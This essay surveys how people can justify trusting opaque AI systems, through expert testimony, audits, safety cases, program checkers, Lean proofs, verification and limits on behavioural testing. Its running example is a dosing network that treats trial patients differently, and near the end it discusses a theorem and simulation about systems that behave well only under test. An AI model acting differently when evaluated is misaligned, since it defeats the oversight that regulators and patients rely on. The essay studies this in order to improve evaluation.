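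To justify the persistence assumption, the doctor needs to know about both the network's performance and its process. A good record helps only with patients like the earlier ones, and for the rest it would help to understand the process. Someone who knows how a thermostat works can predict that a lamp next to it will make it misread the room's temperature, even if nobody has ever put a lamp there. Nobody understands the network that well, so the doctor has to depend more on its record and on the company's intentions.

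### How a layperson can judge an expert

In later work, Hardwig described a layperson's reliance on experts as blind. Alvin Goldman, whose reliabilism underlies Durán's theory, thought this was too pessimistic. In *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), he asks how someone who cannot judge a subject might still decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust, and lists five kinds of evidence that person could use.

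Suppose the dosing company says its system is safe, and a university pharmacologist says it gives the wrong doses to patients with failing kidneys. A hospital board member who trained as an accountant has to decide whom to believe.

She can begin by listening to the two sides argue. She can't assess the statistics, but she may notice that the pharmacologist answers every point the company makes, while the company never answers hers. Goldman counts this as some evidence of greater expertise. He also warns that quick, smooth replies may show only that someone is a skilled or well-coached speaker. A company that can afford to rehearse its witnesses has an advantage here.

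The accountant can also find out what other experts think. It is tempting to count heads, but Goldman shows that agreement is worth little if the experts aren't independent. Let H be the claim that the system is safe, X the event that one auditor concludes that it is safe, and Y the event that another auditor agrees. The two conclusions together multiply the odds on H by

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)].

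Suppose the accountant starts at even odds that the system is safe. The first auditor would approve a safe system 90 per cent of the time and an unsafe one 30 per cent of the time, so his approval multiplies the odds by three and raises the accountant's confidence to 75 per cent. If the second auditor is just as accurate and runs independent tests, her approval multiplies the odds by three again and raises the accountant's confidence to 90 per cent. But suppose the second auditor mainly reads the first one's report, and endorses 80 per cent of his approvals whether the system is safe or not. Her approval then multiplies the odds by 0.8 divided by 0.8, or 1, so the accountant's confidence should stay at 75 per cent. Similarly, ten laboratories that all test the network on data supplied by the company may add little to what one of them found.

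Credentials are another source of evidence. Goldman treats them as a form of agreement, because an examiner certifies people who have learned the methods and facts that the examiner accepts. Credentials therefore help only if the field's methods are good. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise. An accredited AI auditor may run every standard test correctly and still miss a network that treats study patients differently, if none of them checks for that.

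The accountant should also ask what each side has to gain. Goldman reports an analysis of published studies of new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of those funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have paid for studies of the more promising drugs, which would explain some of the gap without any dishonesty. Still, someone who reads only company-funded studies will rarely see an unfavourable result. The dosing company has an interest in approval, and so do an auditor who hopes the company will hire him again and hospital managers who have already paid for the system. Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is harder to spot, because the people an outsider would consult have it too.

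Goldman suggests that an expert's track record may be the best evidence of whether to trust them. Laypeople can use this evidence because some claims that only experts can assess now will be easy for anyone to check later. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens.

Doses are harder to check than eclipse predictions, because a patient may bleed for reasons unrelated to the dose. But the company has made other claims that the accountant can check. It may have promised to report serious faults within a week, or predicted how many bleeds the hospital would see in the first year. If it reported its last three faults promptly, including one that lost it a contract, that is evidence of its honesty as well as its competence. A record of good doses would be evidence about the network,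 but wouldn't show how the company behaves when it has bad news.

### Koskinen and Peters on responsibility

This view assumes that someone at the company can answer for the system. Koskinen (2023) argues in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that nobody can fully answer for an opaque system.

She starts from what she calls the necessary trust view, which she says philosophers who study science as a collective activity largely accept. Scientists can't recheck all their colleagues' work, so they have to trust them not to commit fraud or be reckless, and to make acceptable choices about values, such as which risks of error to accept. Scientific communities try to limit how much trust is needed through training, peer review and records that let others check the work later.

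On this view, a biologist may not know how her microscope works, but she trusts the people who designed it, just as someone crossing a bridge trusts the engineers. Koskinen argues that this is acceptable because those people understand the instrument and can take responsibility for it. No one understands an opaque AI system well enough to do that, so its users have no one to trust in this way. Koskinen describes a printed patch of jumbled colours that makes image classifiers report a toaster, whatever else is in the picture. A scientist would probably notice if a classifier called a seagull a toaster, but could easily miss an equally serious error that was less absurd.

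The dosing network shows why choices about values matter. Lower doses of a blood thinner cause fewer bleeds but more clots, so someone has to decide how to balance the two. The pharmacist who chose the balance in the older, written program could defend it, and the company can defend how heavily it penalised each kind of harm when training the network. But the network may balance them differently for elderly women than for young men, without anyone choosing this or even knowing about it. Koskinen's argument seems strongest in cases like this.

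Koskinen considers whether a scientist and an AI system could count as a single extended agent who takes responsibility for the whole. The philosopher Andy Clark argues that a tool can become part of a person's mind without the person monitoring it, since people don't monitor their own memories either. Koskinen replies that science holds memory to a stricter standard than everyday life does. A historian who remembers the answer to a question still has to give reasons that others can examine, and an opaque system may not provide any. She sees no such problem when a system only suggests a hypothesis that scientists then justify by other means, as largely happened with baricitinib.

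Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, begins his reply by pointing out that many learned systems are not opaque. He cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who found that simpler models often do about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised features. Hospital records of age, weight and kidney function are roughly that kind of data, so the regulator could reasonably ask the company to show that a simpler model gives worse doses.

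Peters mainly argues that to take responsibility for a system, it is enough to be able to design, monitor and control it so that it is reliable and follows accepted procedures. Koskinen, he says, requires a person to understand everything relevant that happens inside it. Parents are responsible if their three-year-old damages a neighbour's property, even though nobody fully understands why he does what he does. Scientists' minds are also opaque, even to the scientists themselves, so if responsibility required full understanding, no scientist could take responsibility for her own conclusions. Peters adds that Koskinen's requirement would give companies an excuse for selling systems they don't understand.

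The example of the child shows less than Peters needs it to. The parents' liability lets the neighbour get his window paid for, but it gives him little reason to believe that the child won't break it. A patient wants to know that a dose is safe before taking it, and compensation for a stroke is a poor substitute. Liability does help indirectly, because a company that expects to pay for strokes has a reason to test more carefully.

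Koskinen answered in 2024, and Peters quotes her answer in his second reply. She accepts that developers can be morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for a tool whose workings they can't vouch for. But she argues that science also needs someone who can explain, when asked, the criteria behind each classification, and that the methods engineers use to explain opaque systems after the fact don't provide those criteria.

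Peters compares this demand with what people accept from a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She can point to the plaques on the scan, describe her training and cite her record of correct diagnoses, but none of this reveals what went on in her brain. Explanation methods can likewise highlight the features that seem to have mattered most to a system's output, and engineers can test the explanation by masking those features to see whether the system does worse. Peters admits that current methods may still need much improvement.

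The comparison is only partly convincing. When the radiologist points to a plaque, a colleague can look at it and agree that plaques are a sign of Alzheimer's. If an explanation method shows that the dosing network lowered a dose because of the hour of a blood test, the doctor has found a fault, which is valuable, but she still has no medical reason for the dose.

Peters also suggests that trust and responsibility come in degrees. Developers earn more of both if they design their system with the scientists who will use it, have it validated by experts, monitor it, and make sure its explanations are faithful enough for the purpose. This narrows the disagreement. The company can't answer for every dose in the way Koskinen wants, but it can answer for its data, its tests and its decision to sell the system, and these cover much of what the regulator needs to ask about.

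### How institutions try to earn trust

Few patients will ever meet the engineers, so institutions try to make it reasonable to trust strangers. Drug regulators require independent testing before they approve a medicine. Scientists have to document their work well enough for others to check it. Peters thinks AI developers need similar arrangements, including a record of the choices and assumptions behind each scientific system, agreed performance measures, and audit procedures.

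But people run these institutions too. Koskinen notes that those who police science must be trustworthy too, and Hardwig similarly points out that a layperson who asks one expert to assess another only ends up depending on more experts. Extra checks can still help if the people doing them have different interests and evidence. A company, a hospital and a government laboratory are less likely to all make the same mistake, or tell the same lie, than the company is to do so alone.

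The company could organise the evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a stated use in stated conditions. A safety case makes explicit what someone has to believe to accept its conclusion. The main claim for the dosing system might be that, over the next year, version 3 will cause fewer than two serious bleeds or clots per hundred adults on this hospital's wards. The company could support this claim like this.

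| Supporting claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Version 3 met the limit in its trial | 24 of 2,000 patients had a serious bleed or clot | Some patients may have bled after the trial stopped counting |
| The hospital's patients resemble the trial's | Ages, kidney function and other medicines are similar | The two groups may differ in something nobody recorded |
| The hospital is running version 3 | A technician compares every parameter with the trial copy each week | Someone could tamper with both copies |
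| The company has reported all its results | It published its trial plan in advance, and its directors signed a statement | The company profits from approval |
| Doctors will notice if results get worse | The ward counts bleeds and clots every month | A small rise could take many months to show |

If the network met the limit in the trial, it should also meet it at the hospital, provided that the hospital has similar patients and the same version of the network, and that the company hasn't hidden bad results. The monthly counts are there in case some of this is wrong.

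Setting out the case like this shows how quickly doubts add up. Suppose the regulator is 95 per cent sure of each of the first four claims, and any of them could fail independently of the others. He should then be only about 81 per cent sure that all four are true. (The system might still be safe if one of them is false, but the argument would no longer show it.)

The regulator also has to know whether the safeguards could fail together. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the trial result is misleading and a 10 per cent chance that the monthly counts would miss a problem. If the two are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 0.5 per cent. But if the company compiles both sets of figures and is willing to hide bad ones, both could fail for the same reason, and the chance that both fail could be as high as 5 per cent. Goldman makes this point about auditors who copy each other. The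 regulator therefore has a reason to have the hospital, rather than the company, do the monthly counts.

The study number does not appear in the table. The company could write this safety case in good faith, with every figure correct, and the regulator could check every row without learning how the study number affects the dose. A safety case can include only the doubts somebody has thought of, and its author usually wants to conclude that the system is safe. The regulator could reduce this problem by paying someone else to argue against it. That critic might ask what the company had done differently for the trial, and its engineers could then tell her about the study number.

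### What outside scrutiny lets people verify

An outsider who reads a published safety case can check whether the conclusion follows from the claims, but not whether the trial results are genuine or whether the company left out a worse trial. Someone independent needs access to the company's records to check those things.

One arrangement is to place an evaluator inside the company. She could read the training instructions, find the line about study numbers and talk to engineers who disagreed with their managers. She could also see the company's unpublished tests. However, the public benefits only if she is free to report what she finds. If the company can edit her report or end her contract, outsiders can verify little more than that she was there. Even without such pressure, she may come to share her colleagues' views after a year of working with them.

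A law can require audits, but how much an audit reveals depends on what the auditor must examine. If he only has to confirm that the company followed its own safety procedures, a company with weak procedures can pass. An outsider would then know that the company had followed its procedures, which is some evidence of honesty, but not that patients were getting the right doses. If the auditor has to test the system himself, his report is also evidence about the doses.

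A hospital can use a public register of auditors to confirm that an auditor exists and has the qualifications he claims. If the register requires him to list his clients, the hospital can also see whether he depends on the company for most of his income. But the register doesn't show whether he did this particular audit well.

Voluntary promises are the weakest of these arrangements, because a company can stop keeping them when they become expensive. They are more useful if they are specific enough for an outsider to verify, such as a promise to publish every audit within 30 days rather than a promise to "take safety seriously". Each time the company publishes an unflattering audit on time, it adds to the kind of track record that Goldman's accountant can judge for herself.

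The evaluator inside the company has the best chance of finding the study number, because someone wrote an instruction about it. But if the network had picked up the habit by accident from old records, there would be no instruction to find, and no engineer could tell her about it.

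## The view that results should be checked instead of trusted

If a stranger claims that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers to check. The stranger's honesty, schooling and past record don't matter. Some computer scientists would like people to treat opaque systems the same way. They argue that someone who can check an answer with little effort doesn't need to make the design assumption or the persistence assumption about whatever produced it.

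### Program checkers and Freivalds's test

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan (1989) generalized this idea in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*. Programmers could already test a program on sample inputs or try to prove it correct on all inputs. Blum and Kannan proposed writing a second program, a checker, that runs every time the first one gives an answer. The checker may also run the first program on other inputs. It must almost always accept the answer if the first program is correct on all inputs, and almost always reject the answer if that answer is wrong.

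They also wanted the checker to be much faster than any known way of computing the answer. Otherwise a programmer could write the program again and compare the two answers, and she might make the same mistake twice.

The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds had found a test of this kind for matrix multiplication in the 1970s. A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying two matrices A and B, each with n rows and n columns, gives a third matrix, AB, of the same size. Each of its n² entries is a sum of n products, so the schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications.

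Suppose a program claims that AB = C. The user tosses a coin n times and writes the results as a column r of 0s and 1s. She multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and separately multiplies C by r. If the program is right, then

A(Br) = Cr

whatever the coins showed, so a mismatch proves that C is wrong. Multiplying a matrix by a single column takes only about n² steps, and she never has to compute AB.

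For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program gives 51 as the last entry. Two coin tosses have four equally likely results.

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | She misses the error |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | She misses the error |
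| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | She catches it |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | She catches it |

A round misses an error at most half the time, however large the matrices are. Let D = AB − C. If C is wrong, D has an entry that isn't zero, say in row i and column j. The user misses the error only if every entry of Dr is zero, including the one in row i:

Dᵢ₁r₁ + Dᵢ₂r₂ + … + Dᵢₙrₙ = 0.

Suppose she tosses the coin for rⱼ last. By then, the other terms add up to some number s. The whole sum will be s if the last coin gives 0, and s + Dᵢⱼ if it gives 1. Since Dᵢⱼ isn't zero, s and s + Dᵢⱼ can't both be zero, so at least one result of the last toss exposes the error.

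If she tosses new coins for each round, the chance that 20 rounds all miss a wrong answer is at most (1/2)²⁰, which is less than one in a million. For matrices with 10,000 rows, the schoolbook method takes a trillion multiplications, while 20 rounds take about six billion steps.

She has to toss the coins after the program has given its answer, because a malicious programmer who knew r in advance could choose a wrong C that would pass. Otherwise the test assumes nothing about the program, which could have been written by someone incompetent or malicious, or changed that morning.

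But the test covers only the answer, so a program that multiplied matrices correctly and also sent patients' records to a stranger would pass every time. When a program fails the test, the user learns that C is wrong but not what AB is.

### Certificates and proof assistants

Some answers are easier to check if they come with a certificate, extra output that lets a simple, trusted checker confirm that an answer is right. Suppose a program gives 6 as the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30. It is easy to see that 6 divides both numbers, but harder to see that nothing larger does. So the program also gives the numbers −1 and 3, because

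(−1 × 84) + (3 × 30) = 6.

Since 84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6, any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 6, so it can't be larger than 6. The user can check the equation with two multiplications and an addition, even if she doesn't know how the program found −1 and 3.

A mathematical proof can be a certificate too, if its author spells out every step in a form that a computer can check. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs. A small part of it, the kernel, checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules. The keyword "sorry" lets an author leave a gap to fill later, so a reader has to make sure that none remain. She doesn't need to know anything about the author, but she must rely on the kernel and any axioms the author added, and confirm that the formal statement means what she thinks it means.

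Until recently, few people wrote formal proofs of new research, because it took so long. In 2026, an OpenAI system's 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, was translated into Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimated that people would need about 132,800 hours for the translation. OpenAI needed 17. Cook's estimate is rough, but the time saved would still be large if it were a hundred times too high.

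### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. Its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, said that OpenAI was including Lean versions of many of the proofs and would add more. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that about 42 per cent of the main results had Lean proofs.

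A mathematician can check a result in that 42 per cent by downloading the proof, running the kernel and reading the statement. For the other results, she has to follow the argument herself or rely on OpenAI. The same model failed on thousands of problems, and a fluent argument with a mistake in it is hard to tell from a correct one.

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. Thezvi points out in *New Math from OpenAI* that all three lacked Lean proofs. This is weaker evidence for Lean than it sounds, because a single error caused all three failures, and more than half of the main results lacked Lean proofs, so the error could easily have fallen among them by chance.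 The better reason to expect fewer such errors in the Lean group is that Lean's kernel would reject a proof that depended on a wrong sign.

OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, and more corrections seem likely. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without Lean proofs. At the end of November, Infobae still put the share with Lean proofs at about 42 per cent, so OpenAI may not have reduced the number of unchecked results much.

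A Lean proof doesn't necessarily confirm the written argument that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a bad proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and this product equals −1. They asked for a Lean version of this argument, but ChatGPT produced a proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it.

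Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. In one step, the paper controls the size of a function's derivatives using four further derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean result needs five and is proved differently. They don't claim the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Mathematicians can therefore have a good deal of confidence in the theorem, but someone who wants to use the four-derivative step in her own research still has to check it.

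### Interactive proofs

*A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) explains that a reader can't ask questions while checking a written proof. In the 1980s, computer scientists showed that a checker who can ask questions can confirm some answers that have no known short written proof.

Suppose someone, called the prover, claims that two diagrams of dots joined by lines are different, meaning that no rearrangement of the dots would turn one into the other. With many dots, there are too many rearrangements to try. So the checker, called the verifier, secretly tosses a coin to pick one diagram, rearranges its dots at random, and asks the prover which diagram it came from. If the diagrams are different, a prover with enough computing power can always tell. If they are the same, the rearranged diagram contains no clue, so the prover can only guess and will be wrong half the time. As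 with Freivalds's test, a false claim has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 rounds.

An interactive proof needs two properties. Completeness means that an honest prover can almost always convince the verifier of a true claim. Soundness means that no prover, however clever or dishonest, has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. The *State of the Art Report* (2023), a review of verified computation, cites Adi Shamir's 1992 result that such proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. However, the prover may need an impractical amount of time.

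Related methods could help the hospital check part of the persistence assumption. If the dosing network ran on the company's servers, the hospital could in principle demand a proof that the approved version 3 produced the 6-milligram recommendation from this patient's record. That would rule out a secret update. It wouldn't show that 6 milligrams was the right dose, only that the company had carried out version 3's arithmetic correctly.

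The theory also assumes that the verifier makes no mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a verifier who is a person questioning a language model and who may misread an answer or overlook a gap. Repeating Freivalds's test makes it more reliable because the coin flips are independent by design, but a person's mistakes often aren't independent. If a doctor misses an error because she doesn't know about a drug interaction, asking twice more doesn't help.

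### Models trained to prove their answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) apply interactive proofs to learned systems. They point out that developers usually measure a model's accuracy as an average over many inputs, which does not guarantee a correct answer for any particular input. Their "self-proving" models give an answer and then try to prove it to a fixed verifier. As a test, they trained a small network of the kind used in language models to compute greatest common divisors and prove that its answers were correct.

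A self-proving model gives a correct answer and a successful proof for most inputs, but not necessarily all, while the verifier's soundness holds for every input. Suppose an ordinary model is right 99 times in 100, and a self-proving one gives a right answer with an acceptable proof 95 times in 100. The ordinary model's user gets one wrong answer in every 100 and can't tell which it is. The self-proving model's user goes without an answer five times in 100, but almost never accepts a wrong one. For a medical calculation that a doctor can redo by hand, the self-proving model is probably better, even though it succeeds less often.

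The difficulty is that someone has to design a verifier for each kind of problem, which is easy for greatest common divisors and much harder for diagnoses. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) explores training the verifier as well as the prover. This could extend the method to problems where nobody can write a verifier, but the user then has to ask whether the verifier's training worked as intended, so the method depends on the design assumption again.

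### Proving something about every answer

Checking one dose does not verify the next. The dosing company might prefer to prove that the network never recommends more than 5 milligrams for a patient with failing kidneys. No method can settle such questions for every possible program, but a computer can sometimes settle them for a particular network with limits on its inputs.

For example, a tiny network might have a single input, k, which measures kidney function within the failing range and runs from 0 to 1. The network computes two intermediate numbers, a = 4k and b = 3k, and recommends a dose of 3 + a − b milligrams. A verification program could work out the range of each number separately. Since a lies between 0 and 4 and b between 0 and 3, it would calculate that the dose is at most 3 + 4 − 0 = 7 milligrams. This bound is correct but too weak to prove that the dose stays within the limit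 of 5. Working out the ranges separately misses the fact that a and b rise together, so a can't be 4 while b is 0.

The program can fix this by splitting the patients into groups by their value of k. For k between 0.75 and 1, a is at most 4 and b is at least 2.25, so the dose is at most 4.75 milligrams. The maximum dose is lower in each of the other three quarters of the range, so the program has proved that no patient gets more than 5 milligrams. The proof covers infinitely many values of k, which testing could not do.

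The number of combinations to check rises quickly as the network gets more inputs. If a patient's record had 20 entries and the program split each into four ranges, it would have to examine about a trillion combinations. Better methods keep track of how the intermediate numbers are related and split only where they need to. Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues (2017) used one such method, Reluplex, on networks of 300 artificial neurons each, designed for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They proved several properties of the networks and found inputs that violated others. Later tools can handle networks with millions of parameters, but mostly for narrower claims, such as that small changes to one photograph won't change how the network classifies it. These methods can't prove that a large language model gives no dangerous advice, because nobody knows how to write that as a condition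 on numbers.

A verification program can have bugs too, and one way to guard against them is to have it prove its results. A model checker is a program that searches the possible states of a design for violations. *iSMC* (2026) describes one that backs up its results with interactive proofs.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most ambitious version of this view, a research programme called guaranteed safe AI. The programme aims to give AI systems quantitative safety guarantees, and the paper argues that the main alternative approaches are inadequate. The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects the outside world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification, provided that the world model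 is correct.

For the dosing system, the world model might be a set of equations for how a dose changes the chances of bleeding and clotting in different patients. The specification might be that no patient's chance of a serious bleed or clot exceeds 2 per cent. The verifier would have to prove that, according to the equations, the network's doses keep every patient's chance within that limit.

If the equations leave out the new antibiotic, the proof is still valid but doesn't apply to patients who take it. Supporters can reply that a world model is at least written down. Pharmacologists can read the equations, notice that the antibiotic is missing and add it, whereas nobody can find such a gap by reading the network's parameters. This is an improvement for dosing, where pharmacologists already use such equations. It helps much less with a general-purpose assistant that advises people on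 their marriages, because nobody has equations for how the advice will affect those people.

The size of the network may be easier to deal with. Developers could have the network propose a short dosing rule, then verify the rule instead of the network. The network could stay opaque, because the hospital would use only the rule. But the hospital would lose whatever accuracy the network gets from patterns too complicated for a short rule.

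### What a proof about a program establishes

Computer scientists were arguing about proofs of programs long before anyone proposed them for AI. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis (1979) argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem only after colleagues have read the proof, explained it to each other, simplified it and used the theorem in their own work, which tends to expose mistakes. In their view, a proof that a large program is correct is too long and dull for anyone to do this with, so people would never have the same confidence in it.

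In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer agreed that such proofs could not guarantee how a program would perform, but he thought the three had given the wrong reason. He argued that a proof's validity does not depend on anyone discussing it, but that the proof concerns an abstract program. The hospital uses a physical machine whose chips can overheat and whose memory can fail, so only experience can show how it behaves.

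Proof assistants answer much of the first argument, because a kernel checks every step the same way however long the proof is. But people still have to read the statement being proved, and part of the reason to trust the kernel is that many people have used it and looked for flaws in it. Mathematicians also want more from a proof than certainty. Infobae reports that a colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee could not understand OpenAI's manuscript on one of his favourite problems. He might accept the result if Lean verified it, but he couldn't build on the ideas.

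Fetzer's argument is harder to answer, but defenders of verification can accept it. A proof about software can be worth having even if it doesn't remove every source of failure. Compilers, the programs that translate programmers' code into machine instructions, provide good evidence of this. Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random test programs and found more than 325 unknown bugs in widely used compilers. They also tested CompCert, a compiler whose developers had proved most of it correct. The errors they found in it were in parts the proof didn't cover. After the developers fixed those, the researchers found no more wrong output in about six years of computer time. The proof didn't cover everything that could go wrong, as Fetzer would have predicted, but it made a large difference.

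### Proving the wrong thing

Each condition the company sets is meant to prevent a problem that somebody has thought of. A network that recommends no drug at all would meet the 5-milligram maximum, but many patients would have clots. If the company added a minimum of 2 milligrams, the dose could still jump between 2 and 5 milligrams from one day to the next.

The same problem arises in research. A passage posted in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), a record of discussions among Lean users, explains that many open problems are worded loosely or ambiguously, so an expert still has to judge whether a verified proof settles the question people meant to ask. OpenAI's later claims about physics led to a similar dispute. The company said that one manuscript contained a rigorous proof that there is a "unified completion" of the Standard Model, physicists' main theory of elementary particles. Peter Woit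 replied in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the manuscript's model has no Higgs field, which gives particles their mass in the Standard Model, and so has nothing to do with that theory. If he is right, the manuscript would not support the company's claim even if its proof were flawless.

A broad specification can cover problems that nobody foresaw. The regulator could require that the dose depend only on a list of medical entries, such as weight, kidney function and other medicines. The company could comply by giving the network only those entries, which would remove the study number and the hour of the blood test even if nobody suspected that either affected the dose. However, trial patients might also have unusually complete records or more frequent blood tests. If the permitted entries still distinguished them from other patients, the network could go on dosing them differently.

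Much of what people want from opaque systems has no easy check. The doctor wants to know whether 6 milligrams will keep this patient from bleeding or clotting over the next month, and no certificate can establish that today. Advice on a business plan or a child's schooling is even harder to check, because people may never agree on whether it was good.

Supporters of checking can respond by dividing the work into parts. If a language model summarises the research on a drug, it can give the exact passage behind each claim, and a pharmacist can look the passages up in a few minutes. She would catch an invented study this way, but to find out that the summary had left out a study showing a serious side effect, she would have to search the literature herself, which is the work she wanted to avoid.

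### Systems that approve their successors

If AI systems help design their replacements, somebody has to decide whether each replacement is safe. One proposal is that a system should hand over control only to a successor it can prove safe. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares (2015), in *Vingean Reflection*, describe an obstacle to this from mathematical logic.

Suppose version 3 of a system designs version 4, which will take an action only after proving that the action is safe. Version 3 can't work through all of version 4's future actions in advance, especially if version 4 is more capable. It needs a general argument instead, which is that version 4 takes only actions it has proved safe, whatever it proves is true, and therefore its actions are safe.

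The middle step causes the trouble. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem about formal systems (sets of axioms and rules) that are strong enough for basic arithmetic. If such a system can prove the sentence "if P is provable in this system, then P is true", it can also prove P. A system that could prove that sentence for every P could therefore prove every P, including 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless. So if version 4 uses the same axioms and rules as version 3, version 3 can't prove in general that what version 4 proves is true. It may be able to prove this for a successor with weaker axioms, but then each version could prove less than the one before. Fallenstein and Soares discuss several partial solutions.

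The obstacle from Löb's theorem arises when a system must approve its successor's proofs before seeing them. If version 4 had to submit each proof before acting, version 3 or a simple independent checker could check it line by line, as Lean's kernel does, and the obstacle would not arise. But version 4 could then act only when it had a proof, and no proof is available for a decision such as the dose of a blood thinner.

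## The view that outward behaviour is not enough

When nobody can prove that a dose is safe, the regulator has to judge the dosing system mostly by how it has behaved so far. Some critics think that good behaviour can never justify relying on an opaque system, and that someone has to look inside it. Others think that even looking inside won't be enough once systems become very capable. Both groups start from the premise that any finite set of observations fits many different systems, which would behave differently in cases nobody has observed.

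### Two systems with the same record

Suppose there are two dosing systems, A and B, and the regulator's trial includes nobody under 40 kilograms. For each patient in the trial, A and B recommend the same dose. But for anyone under 40 kilograms, B recommends the dose for an 80-kilogram patient.

| Patient's weight | Dose from A | Dose from B | In the trial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 kg | 6 mg | 6 mg | Yes |
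| 60 kg | 5 mg | 5 mg | Yes |
| 45 kg | 4 mg | 4 mg | Yes |
| 35 kg | 3 mg | 6 mg | No |

If the company submits one of these systems, the regulator can't tell from the trial which one he has. He could rule out B by testing the system on a 35-kilogram patient, but that wouldn't rule out a system that goes wrong only above 150 kilograms. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, and it also affects theories in physics.

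An enormous number of systems can fit the same record. If only ten possible patients remained untested, and each could get any of 20 doses, about ten trillion systems would fit. Most would be absurd, giving very different doses to nearly identical patients, and the regulator dismisses them because he assumes similar patients get similar doses.

A few tests can be enough to predict a system's output in every case if the tester can make a strong enough assumption about how it works. Suppose a tester knew that a system calculated each dose as a fixed number plus a multiple of the patient's weight plus a multiple of her kidney function. The tester could work out all three numbers from the doses for three well-chosen patients, and then calculate the dose for any other patient. But the tester has no grounds for assuming anything so simple about a network with ten million parameters.

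### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) states this problem as a theorem about systems that may behave differently when tested. He had language models in mind, but his definitions also fit the dosing network.

An *evaluation regime* is a test procedure in which the tester observes a finite set of interactions with the system, such as the regulator's trial. A system has *evaluation awareness* if its behaviour depends on anything it can observe that is statistically related to the test. This requires no thought or intention. The dosing network has it because it gives lower doses to patients with study numbers. A system's *indistinguishability set* for a given regime contains every system that would produce the same results with the same probabilities, so B is in A's set for the trial without light patients.

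The theorem has three conditions:

1. The tester observes behaviour in only finitely many interactions.
2. The possible systems include some whose behaviour can depend on signs of the test.
3. Two of the possible systems behave identically in every interaction the tester can observe, but differently in some others.

If these hold, no test of behaviour under that regime can tell the two systems apart. The proof works out how likely each possible record of the test is. Leaving out some notation, the probability of a record is

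P(question 1) × P(answer 1) × P(question 2) × P(answer 2) × …,

where each probability takes into account what came before. The tester's procedure fixes the probabilities of the questions, so they are the same for both systems. By the third condition, the probabilities of the answers are the same too. Every possible record is therefore equally likely to come from either system. If the tester's rule passes a safe system 95 per cent of the time, it also passes the unsafe one 95 per cent of the time, however long the test.

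The proof depends almost entirely on the third condition. If two systems behave alike in every test, it is unsurprising that the tests can't tell them apart. The proof doesn't need the second condition, since A and B differ only for light patients and neither responds to being tested.

Evaluation awareness matters because adding test cases, the usual remedy, doesn't reveal it. The regulator can expose B by adding light patients to his trial, but he can't expose the effect of study numbers this way, because every new trial patient has one too.

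Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulation of agents crossing a grid that contains deadly lava. In the tests, guardrails always surround the bridge, but in use they are there only half the time. One agent avoids the lava with or without guardrails, and another takes a risky shortcut when they are missing. Over 100,000 test runs, the careful agent failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the other 0.008 per cent. In use, the careful agent failed 0.024 per cent of the time and the other about 48 per cent. A tester who thought to remove the guardrails would have found the difference in a few runs.

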